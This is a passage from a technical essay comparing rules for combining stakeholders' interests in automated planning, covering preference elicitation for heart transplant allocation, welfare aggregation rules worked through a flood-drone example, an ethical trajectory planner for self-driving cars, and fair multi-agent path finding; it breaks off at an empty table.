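The most likely explanation is that the data couldn't separate the weights properly. In the critical model, 13 pairs of estimates had correlations above 0.8. Gros and colleagues therefore cut the models from 23 and 25 parameters to about 14 each before testing them. They fitted the smaller models to four fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. Accuracy averaged 63.8% and ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%. The test left out the 3.4% of answers that chose neither option, so random guessing would have scored 50%, about 14 percentage points below the models' average.

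Some of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement, since one set of weights can't predict people who want different things. The participants' agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This was in a group where 80% were between 18 and 24 and only 8% relied mainly on their own car.

Such a sample can support the claim that researchers can derive a working formula from people's choices, but it doesn't justify the word "societal" in the title. Surveying a thousand more students would make the estimates more precise, but they would still reflect only students' views. Gros and colleagues accept that their formula represents the middle of student opinion, and they propose a feedback loop for revising it with wider public input. The participants also judged as outsiders, on behalf of society, so their weights reflect how some observers rank harms to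 a pedestrian rather than how pedestrians rank them. Likewise, a survey of students would be a poor substitute for asking the village about insulin.

### Averaging preferences about heart transplants

Lung allocation in the United States already uses weights derived partly from the analytic hierarchy process. Participants saw pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decided which should matter more, all else being equal. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that people should be asked about ends rather than means. They had people compare the results of whole transplant systems and used software to determine the allocation rule.

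On one screen, participants compared two systems. In the first, 53.5% of patients who didn't get a transplant survived for a year, against 67.4% in the second. The second also did better on most other measures, but it gave transplants to 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, against 62.6% in the first. Participants could prefer either system or answer "too close to call".

The method assumes that each person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of six objectives, each scaled from 0 to 1. When someone prefers outcome x to outcome y, the software eliminates any weights that would score y higher. It picks the next pair so that its current best estimate scores both outcomes equally, so either answer eliminates some of the remaining weights. After at most 30 such questions, a second procedure, if needed, has the person rank small samples of candidate outcomes and discards those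 that the answers so far rule out. It continues until the estimated weights are within a set distance of the person's own. This guarantee assumes error-free answers, which people don't always give.

Twenty-six people from academic communities finished, answering 40 questions on average, and another 22 dropped out. More than half of those who finished had doctorates. The demographic table covers age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any participant had waited for a heart transplant.

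| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels (shorter is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

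Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. Their own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" ones. The 80.0% is more comparable to Gros and colleagues' 63.8%, because guessing would score 50% in both cases. Fitting separate weights to each person may explain part of the difference, though the tasks were too different to be sure. Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in words. For these participants, language models given those explanations predicted at most 79.2% of the answers, while the weighted sums predicted 82.3%.

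Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation with real patient records from April to December 2019, the policy reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a policy that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most life years from it reached 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pursuing life years, and the other five weights added little.

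When every person's score is a weighted sum, the average of their scores for an outcome equals the score under their average weights, so the policy maximises average satisfaction among the participants. However, the average can hide a minority with strong views. The standard deviation of the weights for hard-to-match patients is larger than the mean, and since weights can't be negative, a few participants must have cared a great deal about this objective while most cared little.

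Averaging also requires a common scale across participants. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and waiting times. If each person's weights must add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average is (0.75, 0.25). Zilberstein and colleagues also use a version in which the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second person's weights are then about (0.71, 0.71), and the average, rescaled to add up to 1, is about (0.71, 0.29). This gives the second person more influence, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

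### Can anyone compare one person's welfare with another's?

Robbins's objection from the 1930s applies to that example. A person's choices show how they trade one thing against another, but not how much the outcome matters to them compared with somebody else. The residents would make the same choices if their true scores were all twice as high, so no experiment on the residents alone, however large, can establish that one of their points is worth one of the hospital's.

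This is correct, so the board can't call the weighted sum a measurement of total welfare, but it can still use the sum to make a decision. The board can define the ends of the scales by needs instead of feelings, so that 0 means nobody gets essential medicine and 100 means everyone gets it in time. It can then ask itself a swing question across stakeholders, such as whether it would rather move the village or the hospital from 0 to 100. The answer is a value judgement that the board can publish and defend.

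The comparison may not need to be exact. With the board's weights, Plan C stays ahead as long as a residents' point is worth at least 79% of what the board assumed, so members who disagree about the precise rate can still agree on the plan.

### Will stakeholders exaggerate?

People who know that their scores affect which plan is chosen have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the hospital claims that Plan A is worth 100 to it and every other plan 0. With the board's weights, A now beats C by 58.5 to 51.5. If the residents respond by giving C 100 and the rest 0, C moves back ahead by 56 to 49.5. If the operator then does the same for A, A wins by 55 to 45. Plan B, the compromise, now scores 0 because it is nobody's favourite.

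Wohlrab and Garlan warn that stakeholders may over-rate some attributes to counter other people's conflicting preferences. A fixed range doesn't prevent this, since every false score above lies between 0 and 100. Consistency checks don't prevent it either, because a careful liar can answer every question as if they held different weights. The two studies also don't show how serious the problem is, because their participants had little to gain from a false answer, whereas a transplant centre might have a lot.

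The best protection against exaggeration is to ask stakeholders for as little as possible. Planners can use flight logs and forecasts to estimate when the insulin will arrive, so the residents needn't report it, and inflated claims about it are easy to check. The residents need to report only their trade-offs, which no one else can supply. The board can collect those in March, before anyone knows which plans it will consider in November, although a hospital that expects to compete with villages for drones could still guess which answers would help it. Planners can also use mechanisms that reward honest reporting, and Zilberstein and colleagues mention that a rule of this kind could replace their average.

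## Choosing the rule that combines the interests

Even when the scores are comparable, the emergency board needs a rule for combining each plan's three scores into one ranking. There are three Pareto-optimal plans for the flood, and different sensible rules rank different ones first.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 63.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | A |
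| Weighted sum, board's weights | 55.75 | 55.85 | 62.50 | 49.13 | C |
| Max-min (lowest score) | 20 | 52 | 40 | 45 | B |
| Nash product | 144,000 | 180,960 | 144,000 | 123,750 | B |
| Ordered weights, 5:3:1 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 45.6 | 47.8 | B |
| Hospital first | 90 | 60 | 40 | 55 | A |
| Residents first | 20 | 52 | 90 | 45 | C |
| Floor of 50 for everyone | fails | passes | fails | fails | B |

### The weighted sum and the plan it can't reach

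The weighted sum is W = w_H·u_H + w_R·u_R + w_O·u_O, where each u is a stakeholder's score and each w is their weight. A point gained by any stakeholder raises W, and the weights act as exchange rates that anyone can read and object to. With the board's weights (0.45 for the residents, 0.275 for each of the others), one point for the residents is worth about 1.6 points for the hospital.

The rate is the same at every level, however, so a large enough gain for people who are already doing well can outweigh any loss to people who are doing badly. This is why equal weights select Plan A, which gives the village a score of 20. Raising the residents' weight far enough switches the choice from A directly to C, and no set of weights selects B.

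To see why, imagine that the duty officer tosses a fair coin and flies A on heads and C on tails. The expected scores are 65 for the hospital, 55 for the residents and 60 for the operator. Plan B gives them 60, 52 and 58. Whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1, the coin's weighted sum is higher than B's by

5w_H + 3w_R + 2w_O,

which is at least 2. But the coin's weighted sum is also the average of A's and C's. If the average of two numbers is higher than B's total, at least one of the two is higher as well. So either A or C beats B at every set of weights.

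On a graph of the scores, B lies in a dent in the Pareto front, behind the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can only pick plans on the outer edge, which is also why it could not pick the compromise worth (⅗, ⅗) in Kurz and colleagues' example. An engineer who tries hundreds of weights will therefore never see B, and may wrongly tell the board that no compromise exists.

### Harsanyi's theorem

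In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many people read as a defence of weighted sums. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each stakeholder's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, so there is a score u_i such that the stakeholder always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u_i.
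- The board's preferences obey the same axioms, with a score W.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the board.

It follows that W = a₁u₁ + … + a_n·u_n + c for some constants. If the board also prefers a lottery whenever some stakeholder prefers it and nobody objects, the weights a_i are positive.

In outline, the proof starts from the third assumption, which means that W depends only on the stakeholders' expected scores. Mixing two lotteries half and half puts each u_i, and also W, halfway between their values under the two lotteries. The same holds for any other proportions, so W must be a weighted sum of the u_i plus a constant, because no other function behaves this way.

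In the flood example, if all three stakeholders prefer the coin to Plan B, the assumptions require the board to prefer it too. The coin's W is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of those plans must have a higher W than B, and B can't be the board's favourite. A board that ranks B first has to give up one of the assumptions or deny that all three stakeholders prefer the coin.

It could reasonably deny this. The flood scores came from trade-offs between outcomes that were certain, and nobody asked the residents about gambles. If their attitude to risk follows the square root of their score, the coin is worth (√20 + √90)/2 ≈ 6.98 to them and B is worth √52 ≈ 7.21, so they would rather have B for certain.

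Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a related objection. The u_i in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles. Adding them up amounts to utilitarianism only if they also measure how well off people are, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do. For example, a cautious hospital and a reckless one could have the same needs but different u_i.

The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. A board that valued the hospital a thousand times as much as the village would satisfy every assumption. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and fixed weights cause further problems when they don't. It is best read as a consistency condition, under which a board that accepts the assumptions, and accepts the scores as measures of attitudes to risk, ought to use some weighted sum.

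Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which a person chooses between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen one. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people don't know what position in society they will occupy. Rawls concluded that they would protect the worst position.

### Rules that favour the worst-off

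Max-min ranks plans by their lowest score, W = min(u_H, u_R, u_O). It adapts an idea that Rawls meant for the basic institutions of a society. Max-min picks B, whose lowest score is 52, and ranks D above both A and C, even though D is worse than B for everyone.

The rule compares plans only by their lowest scores. A plan worth 53 to everybody would beat one that gave the village 52 and the other two 100 each. The result also depends heavily on the scales. If an analyst recorded the residents' scores from 0 to 50, B's lowest score would fall to 26 and C would win with 40.

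Max-min also treats whoever has the lowest score as the worst-off, so it can put a contractor with high costs ahead of a village without medicine. Plan C loses to B because the hospital and the operator both score 40 under C. If the hospital's score rose to 60, C would still lose because of the operator's costs alone. A board that wants max-min to protect people in need should probably leave the operator out of the calculation.

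The Nash product multiplies the scores, W = u_H × u_R × u_O. John Nash derived it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It compares proportional changes. Moving from A to B multiplies the residents' score by 2.6, the hospital's by 0.67 and the operator's by 0.725. Together these multiply W by about 1.26, so B ranks higher. Halving the residents' scale halves every plan's product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so this is the only rule so far whose ranking is unaffected by the analyst's mistake.

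Its weakness is that the result depends on where each party's zero is set. Nash measured each party's gains from what it would get if the bargaining failed. If the village would score 20 with no drones at all, its gains are 0 under A, 32 under B and 70 under C, and C now beats B by 112,000 to 111,360. The board therefore needs an agreed account of what would happen if nobody flew. A party can also veto plans by reporting zeros. If the hospital claims that every plan except A is worth 0 to it, every other product becomes 0 and A wins, whatever the others report.

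Ordered weights, also known as generalised Gini weights, are assigned by rank rather than by party. The rule sorts each plan's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, Plan A gets (5 × 20 + 3 × 80 + 1 × 90)/9 = 47.8 and Plan B gets 54.9. For these particular weights, the result equals the average score multiplied by one minus the Gini index, the measure Iwase and colleagues used for waiting times. Equal weights give a plain average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives max-min, so the board can set the rule anywhere between the two.

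One drawback of ordered weights is that the score of a party with no stake in a choice can decide it. Suppose one plan gives the hospital 85 and the village 40, and a second gives both of them 55. If the operator scores 10 under either plan, the 5:3:1 rule picks the second plan, by 270 to 255 before dividing by 9. If the operator scores 100 under either, it picks the first, by 555 to 540. Ordered weights also can't give the village more weight than the operator on principle, because they are assigned by the rank of each score, whichever party it belongs to.

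### Priorities and floors

A strict priority order, or lexicographic rule, ranks plans by one party's score and uses the next party's score only to break ties. Putting the hospital first gives plan A, and putting the residents first gives plan C. This rule suits a board that won't give up insulin for any amount of money. But it treats a one-point gain for the first party as worth more than any loss to everyone else, and since exact ties are rare, the scores of lower-ranked parties rarely affect the choice.

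One repair is to count small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose plans A, B and C score 90, 86 and 82 for residents and 40, 50 and 60 for the hospital. If differences of up to 5 points in the residents' scores count as ties, and the hospital's score breaks ties, then B beats A and C beats B. But A beats C, because their residents' scores are 8 points apart. Rounding the residents' scores to fixed bands before comparing them prevents this, although two nearly equal scores can then land in different bands.

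A floor is a minimum score that no plan may fall below. A floor of 50 for everyone rules out plans A and D because the village scores below 50, and plan C because the hospital and the operator do. The case for floors is that some needs should be met however much other people would gain if they weren't. Floors are also easy to explain to the people they protect.

Floors eliminate plans without ranking the rest, so they have to be combined with another rule. With a floor of 40, B, C and D all survive, and another rule has to choose among them. With a floor of 53, no plan survives, so the planner needs a fallback, such as relaxing the floors in an agreed order. With any floor above 40 and up to 52, only B survives, whatever the weights are. The choice of floor can therefore matter more than the choice of weights. With a floor of 50, the one-point difference between 49 and 50 also decides whether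 a plan is eliminated, which is hard to defend when the scores are estimates.

### Tossing a coin between plans

The coin toss that showed B to be out of reach could also be used to choose the plan. If the chance of flying A is between 45% and about 54%, all three parties have a higher expected score than under B. But after the toss, either the village scores 20 or the hospital and the operator score 40, whereas B would have given everyone at least 52.

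Whether deciding by coin toss is fair depends on when the board applies its rule. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, distinguish two methods. The board can use the rule to combine the stakeholders' expected scores, which judges fairness before the toss, or it can combine their actual scores under each result and then average the combined scores, which judges fairness after the toss.

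| Rule | Plan B | Coin, judged before | Coin, judged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Max-min | 52 | 55 | 30 |
| Nash (cube root of the product) | 56.6 | 59.9 | 52.4 |

The weighted sum gives the same answer whether it is applied before or after the draw, but max-min and Nash favour the coin before it and B after it. According to Kim and colleagues, judging after the draw generally suits cases where a single run matters most, while judging before it suits policies that run many times and whose rewards accumulate. If the drones flew every week, the board could alternate A and C and get the averages without gambling, provided a good week made up for a bad one, which it doesn't with insulin.

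In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem with a coin-toss example. If two villages have equal needs and there is one indivisible crate of medicine, sending it to the first village gives scores of 100 and 0, sending it to the second gives 0 and 100, and tossing a coin gives each an expected 50. An equally weighted sum averages 50 per village in every case, so it rates a fair draw the same as simply favouring the first village. Diamond thought the draw was better, which means rejecting the assumption that the board's own preferences obey expected utility. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that being denied a fair chance is a harm and belongs in the scores. That preserves the theorem, but the scores then have to describe how the board made the decision as well as what the drones delivered.

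*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) examines when randomising decisions improves the available trade-offs. It separates the utility of a decision-maker, such as a bank, from the utilities of the people it decides about, and a social planner judges how evenly those people's utilities are spread across groups. In a lending example with German credit data, the bank's utility is its expected profit, and the planner either adds up the gaps between groups (an egalitarian measure) or looks at the worst-off group (a Rawlsian one). With a separate threshold for each group, the bank could nearly reach the best Rawlsian score and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all egalitarian unfairness left it with less than 75%. Policies that randomised some decisions were fairer by the egalitarian measure than fixed thresholds that gave the bank the same utility.

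Gupta and colleagues derive conditions on the stakeholders' utilities for this to happen, and the flood shows one way it can. Here the operator is the decision-maker, and unfairness is the gap between the hospital's and the village's scores. Plan B has a gap of 8 and gives the operator 58. Flying A with a probability of 45% and C otherwise also gives the operator an expected 58, but it reduces the gap in expected scores to 4, with 62.5 for the hospital and 58.5 for the village. The lottery helps because A favours the hospital and C favours the village, so their inequalities partly cancel. If both plans favoured the hospital, mixing them would only average the two gaps.

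This measure uses expected utilities, so it reflects fairness before the draw. A bank with thousands of applicants can expect each group's average to be close to its expected value, though each applicant is still either accepted or rejected. With a single flood, outcomes don't average out, so a board would need a better reason than a smaller expected gap to choose the coin over B.

### Comparing many rules at once

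A board that can't agree on a rule could look at the plans that several rules would produce. Kim and colleagues do this for generalised means, a family of rules with the formula

M_p(u) = ((u₁^p + … + u_N^p)/N)^(1/p),

where N is the number of stakeholders. At p = 1 this is the plain average. Lower values of p make low scores matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the Nth root of the product, which ranks plans as the Nash product does, and at p = −∞ it becomes max-min. In the flood, A wins when p is above about 0.35 and B wins below that.

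The aim is to find a small portfolio of plans (Kim and colleagues work with policies, which fix an action for every situation) that covers the whole family. For every p from −∞ to 1, some member of the portfolio must achieve at least a share α of the best possible value, for instance 90%. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the best policy at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α). This p is low enough that the same policy also reaches the required share at every lower p, including max-min.
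2. Search for a higher p up to which that policy is still good enough, by repeatedly halving the interval that remains.
3. Find the best policy at the new p, add it to the portfolio and search again, stopping when the search reaches p = 1.

The search doesn't need to test every p, because M_p never decreases as p rises. If a policy's value at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best value at the upper end, the policy is good enough for every p in between.

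Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio's size grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. It holds only if every reward is positive, because a reward of 0 would make κ infinite.

They tested the method on a simulated taxi serving four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after an imagined disaster, and on real data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that has health workers phone some of the mothers enrolled in its programmes. The shares below are for the value of p at which each portfolio does worst.

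| Test | Policies in portfolio | Share of best value | Same number of random values of p | Optimisations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 62 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 69 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 144 |

A version that needs less computation, because it runs only one optimisation per policy, reached 0.921, 0.990 and 0.92. In all the tests, Kim and colleagues chose from finite sets of policies they had trained beforehand, so each optimisation was much easier than training a new policy. The guarantee also assumes exact optimisation. One taxi portfolio had a target of 0.9 but reached 0.87, probably because of randomness in training.

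A more basic limit for the flood board is that generalised means treat all stakeholders alike. The portfolio therefore shows how much the choice of plan depends on concern for low scores, but not how much it depends on whose scores they are. Plan B alone comes within 11% of the best value at every p, so a portfolio with a target slightly looser than 90% could contain only B. Plan C would never appear, even at a stricter target, although the board's own weights select it. To see how the weights affect the choice, the board would have to vary them separately.

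### A planner for self-driving cars

The best-known attempt to build several of these rules into one vehicle planner came from the Technical University of Munich. In 2021, Geisslinger and four colleagues proposed a cost function for distributing risk among road users. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp then turned it into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in a journal in 2023).

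The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact and ignores age and gender. The planner rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, which sets a floor on safety, and chooses the remaining path with the lowest sum of risk, comfort and mobility costs. If every path exceeds the maximum, it falls back to considering risk alone, which gives safety strict priority.

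The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

J_B, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, is the average risk across road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R multiplies each person's risk by a number r, from 0 to just under 1, that represents how responsible they are for the danger, then adds up the results. Because the planner subtracts J_R, it gives less weight to the risk faced by someone who breaks traffic rules.

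Geisslinger and colleagues intended the planner never to gain by endangering a responsible person. The formulas in the preprint don't quite ensure this, because they divide J_B by the number of road users but not J_R. With five road users and r = 0.5, that person's risk would have a combined coefficient of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 across the two terms, so increasing it would lower the cost. This is probably a slip in the notation, and dividing J_R by the number of road users too would fix it.

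Even with better notation, the equality term can lead the planner to choose a path that raises one person's risk and makes nobody safer. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.03, while another gives both of them 0.03, and the greatest harm is the same on both paths. With equal weights, the first path's total is 0.04 (0.02 for average risk plus 0.02 for inequality) and the second's is 0.03, so the planner would choose the second, which has the lower total. Under these formulas, this can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

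Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. But the harm to others in the simulated accidents was similar for both planners. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so they left the responsibility term out of the test. The university (TUM, 2023) announced that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow.

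*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the complaint as a lack of transparency about how the designers selected the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit legal and social expectations. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports two further points from the debate: that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

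They do conflict, as the cyclist example shows, but that alone is a weak objection, since weights exist to settle conflicts. The complaint about selection is more serious. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that a social consensus should determine the weights, so their equal weights were a placeholder.

They don't appear to have published a direct reply. But Geisslinger (2024), *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation submitted in October 2023, addresses some of the same questions. To find weights, Geisslinger asked volunteers nine questions about how to distribute risk and kept the answers of 247 people. The average weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is decent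 evidence that the three principles capture how these people think. But 80% of the participants were men, most were German, and their weights varied widely. Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise and not a consensus.

These weights at least avoid the problem with the cyclist, since 0.12 is less than half of 0.53. In a new round of 2,000 simulations, they led to slightly more total harm than minimising average risk alone (15.21 against 14.90). Compared with the selfish planner, they raised harm to the car's occupants by 0.51 and cut harm to everyone else by 0.84. The car's average risk was about 50% higher than under the selfish planner, though still tiny. Minimising the greatest possible harm alone produced the highest risks of the three principles, presumably because it ignores how likely the harm is.

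Geisslinger also considered and rejected choosing between paths at random. He argued that the cost function identifies a best path, and that driving any other would be even harder to justify. His argument is reasonable for a car that makes a new plan ten times a second, but it relies on the best option always being a single path. Under a rule that assesses fairness before the draw, choosing at random between plans can be better than any single plan, as with A and C.

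Other researchers have since changed parts of the planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) still assigned risks according to ethical principles, but worked on better predictions of where other road users will go. Suryana and colleagues replaced the principles with the viewpoints of a policymaker, the driver and a cyclist. From each viewpoint, they scored four ways for a car to deal with a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. When the three viewpoints had equal weight, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This surprising result may be partly because the cyclist's score falls when a car follows for too long, as well as when it passes too close.

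Suryana and colleagues multiply the weighted sum by a balance factor to stop anyone from being ignored. The factor is 1 for equal weights and 0 if any party's weight is 0. It depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies all four options' scores by the same number and can't change which option wins. It can show that the weights are lopsided, but it doesn't protect the cyclist the way a floor on the cyclist's score would.

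Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view, although a driver with the car in their blind spot faces a different risk. Their own planner estimates risk from each road user's perspective and minimises a simple average, without terms for equality or the greatest harm. Compared with a selfish planner in 683 simulated scenarios, it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A version that considered only other people's risk produced the highest overall risk of the three. These percentages may not carry over to real traffic, because the other simulated vehicles didn't react to the car either, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its movements.

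## Computing joint plans that several stakeholders can compare

The emergency board has been comparing four finished plans, but a planner first has to find such plans among an enormous number of candidates. A drone on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, so it has five actions at each step and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible ten-step plans. Two drones have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint plans, and each further drone multiplies the number by about 9.8 million.

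Planners keep the computation manageable partly by using what Rădulescu and colleagues call loose couplings, where each agent directly affects only a few others. Suppose ten drones, each with five possible actions, fly in a row and can interfere only with their neighbours. Listing the possible actions of the nine neighbouring pairs at one step takes 9 × 25 = 225 entries, instead of 9.8 million for all ten drones together. A stakeholder's score can remove this saving by linking all the drones. If the village needs a minimum total amount of water, the value of one drone's delivery depends on what the other nine bring.

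Agents can also block one another. A central planner can decide which drone goes through a narrow gap first, but drones that plan separately may each serve a different client, and then each one's best route depends on what it expects the others to do. Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two commuters. A taxi takes 10 units of time and costs 20, or 10 each if they share it. The train costs each of them 5 but takes 30. If both give a unit of cost twice the weight of a unit of time, the total burden for each is 30 for the shared taxi, 40 for the train and 50 for a taxi alone. Sharing is best for both, but if each expects the other to take the train, both take the train. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone. The commuters could avoid it with a binding agreement to share.

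### Shared outcomes and separate outcomes

Rădulescu and colleagues separate reward from utility. The reward an agent receives is a list of results, one for each objective, such as cost and time. The utility is the value that the agent's user puts on the whole list.

| | Team utility | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | A football team: one result, and all the players want the same thing from it | Players on a quest in an online game: all receive the same experience points, currency and gear, but value them differently |
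| **Individual reward** | Not a realistic case | Two commuters, each with their own cost and journey time |

They rule out the remaining combination because agents that receive different results have different utilities, even if their users would value any given result identically. The flood case combines a team reward with a third kind of utility, social choice, in which somebody (here the board) weighs the individual utilities on everyone's behalf.

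Whether stakeholders all receive the same results or individual ones affects which plans a planner can safely discard. When everyone receives the same results, they can all agree to drop a plan that does worse than another on every objective. When rewards are individual, a joint plan may give one commuter a result that no other plan beats, but give the other commuter a result that is worse in both cost and time than an alternative.

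### One plan or a set of plans

A board that has chosen its weights can have the planner compute the single best plan for them. Alternatively, the planner can compute a coverage set, which contains at least one best plan for every combination rule the board might turn out to want. If F is the set of feasible plans and 𝒲 the set of rules under consideration, C is a coverage set when

max_{p ∈ C} W(p) = max_{p ∈ F} W(p) for every rule W in 𝒲.

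Rădulescu and colleagues define the coverage set for the utility functions a user might have over several objectives. The definition also applies to the board if each stakeholder's score counts as an objective. In the flood example, the coverage set is A, B and C if the board might use any rule that rewards higher scores. If the board will only use a weighted sum, A and C are enough, because no weights select B. This smaller set, called a convex coverage set, takes less work to compute but leaves out B, the compromise plan.

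Fixing the weights first makes sense if the board knows them and they will still apply when the drones take off. Planning this way is also much easier with a weighted sum, which a planner can add up step by step, than with a rule such as max-min. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, building a non-linear rule into the planner typically makes the problem intractable, so the best plan may be impossible to compute even when the rule is known.

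They also recommend a coverage set when the weights will become known later, as when market prices keep moving while the planner runs, and when nobody can write the weights down at all. A patient choosing a treatment may be unable to say how many side effects a higher chance of a cure is worth, but can still choose between treatments. The duty officer in November is in a similar position, and can easily compare three plans with three scores each in ten minutes.

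Three hundred plans would be too many to compare, and coverage sets tend to grow as agents are added. One way to shorten the list is Lorenz optimality, which drops a plan if another has at least the same total but spreads it more evenly. In the flood example, Plans B and C have the same total but B's scores are closer together, so the test drops C, the plan that the board's own weights select. Like max-min, the test treats all stakeholders alike, so a board that wants to give some of them more weight should apply its weights before anyone shortens the list for fairness.

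For individual rewards, Rădulescu and colleagues described the right way to generalise coverage sets as an open question in 2019.

### Fair Conflict-Based Search

Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, build fairness into the search for a plan. Each drone gets a value from reaching its destination and pays a cost for every step, including steps spent waiting. Its welfare is the value minus the total cost. The algorithm extends conflict-based search, an established way to plan for many robots without considering every combination of their paths:

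1. Find the shortest path for each drone as if the others didn't exist.
2. Look for a conflict, where two drones would be in the same place at the same time or would swap places.
3. If there is one, make two copies of the plan. In one copy, ban the first drone from that place at that time, and in the other, ban the second. Find a new path for the banned drone only, then return to step 2 with the cheapest copy not yet examined.
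4. If there is no conflict, compare the drones' welfare. Keep the plan if every pair of drones is within a set tolerance of each other.
5. Once no copies are left, remove any kept plan that fails max-min or proportional fairness. The second test fails a plan if switching to another would produce percentage gains in welfare that add up to more than the percentage losses.
6. Return the remaining plan with the highest total welfare.

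Ordinary conflict-based search stops at the first conflict-free plan, because that plan is optimal for its objective. The fair version has to explore every branch, since that plan may fail the later tests.

Suppose a survey drone and a parcel drone each need four steps and would reach the same crossing at the same time. The survey drone's flight is worth 20 and costs 3 per step. The parcel drone's is worth 8 and costs 1 per step. One of them has to wait for a step.

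| | Survey drone's welfare | Parcel drone's welfare | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone waits | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Parcel drone waits | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

With a tolerance of 3, only the first plan passes step 4, so fairness lowers total welfare by 2 points. With a tolerance of 6, both plans pass, but step 5 then rejects both, leaving the planner with no plan. The second plan fails max-min because its lowest welfare is 3, while the first plan's is 4. The first fails proportional fairness because switching to the second would raise the survey drone's welfare by 60% and lower the parcel drone's by only 25%. Anand and colleagues chart their results for each kind of fairness separately, so their charts don't show how often the two tests conflict.

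The search can also fail when the drones have no conflict. If their routes never crossed, their welfare would be 8 and 4, and a tolerance of 3 would reject the only plan the search produces. A plan in which the survey drone hovered for one step would pass, but it would cut that drone's welfare to 5 and help nobody. The search never generates this plan because it delays drones only to settle conflicts. Leaving the plan out is probably for the best, but it contradicts Anand and colleagues' theorem that the algorithm finds a fair plan whenever one exists. Their proof assumes that the search generates every feasible plan.

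They tested the algorithm on four standard grid maps, with 100 random sets of starts and destinations per setting. They also tested a second algorithm, Fair-ICTS, which sets a number of steps for each drone, checks every joint plan with those lengths, and adds steps one at a time.

| Map | Size | Run time of Fair Conflict-Based Search |
|---|---|---|
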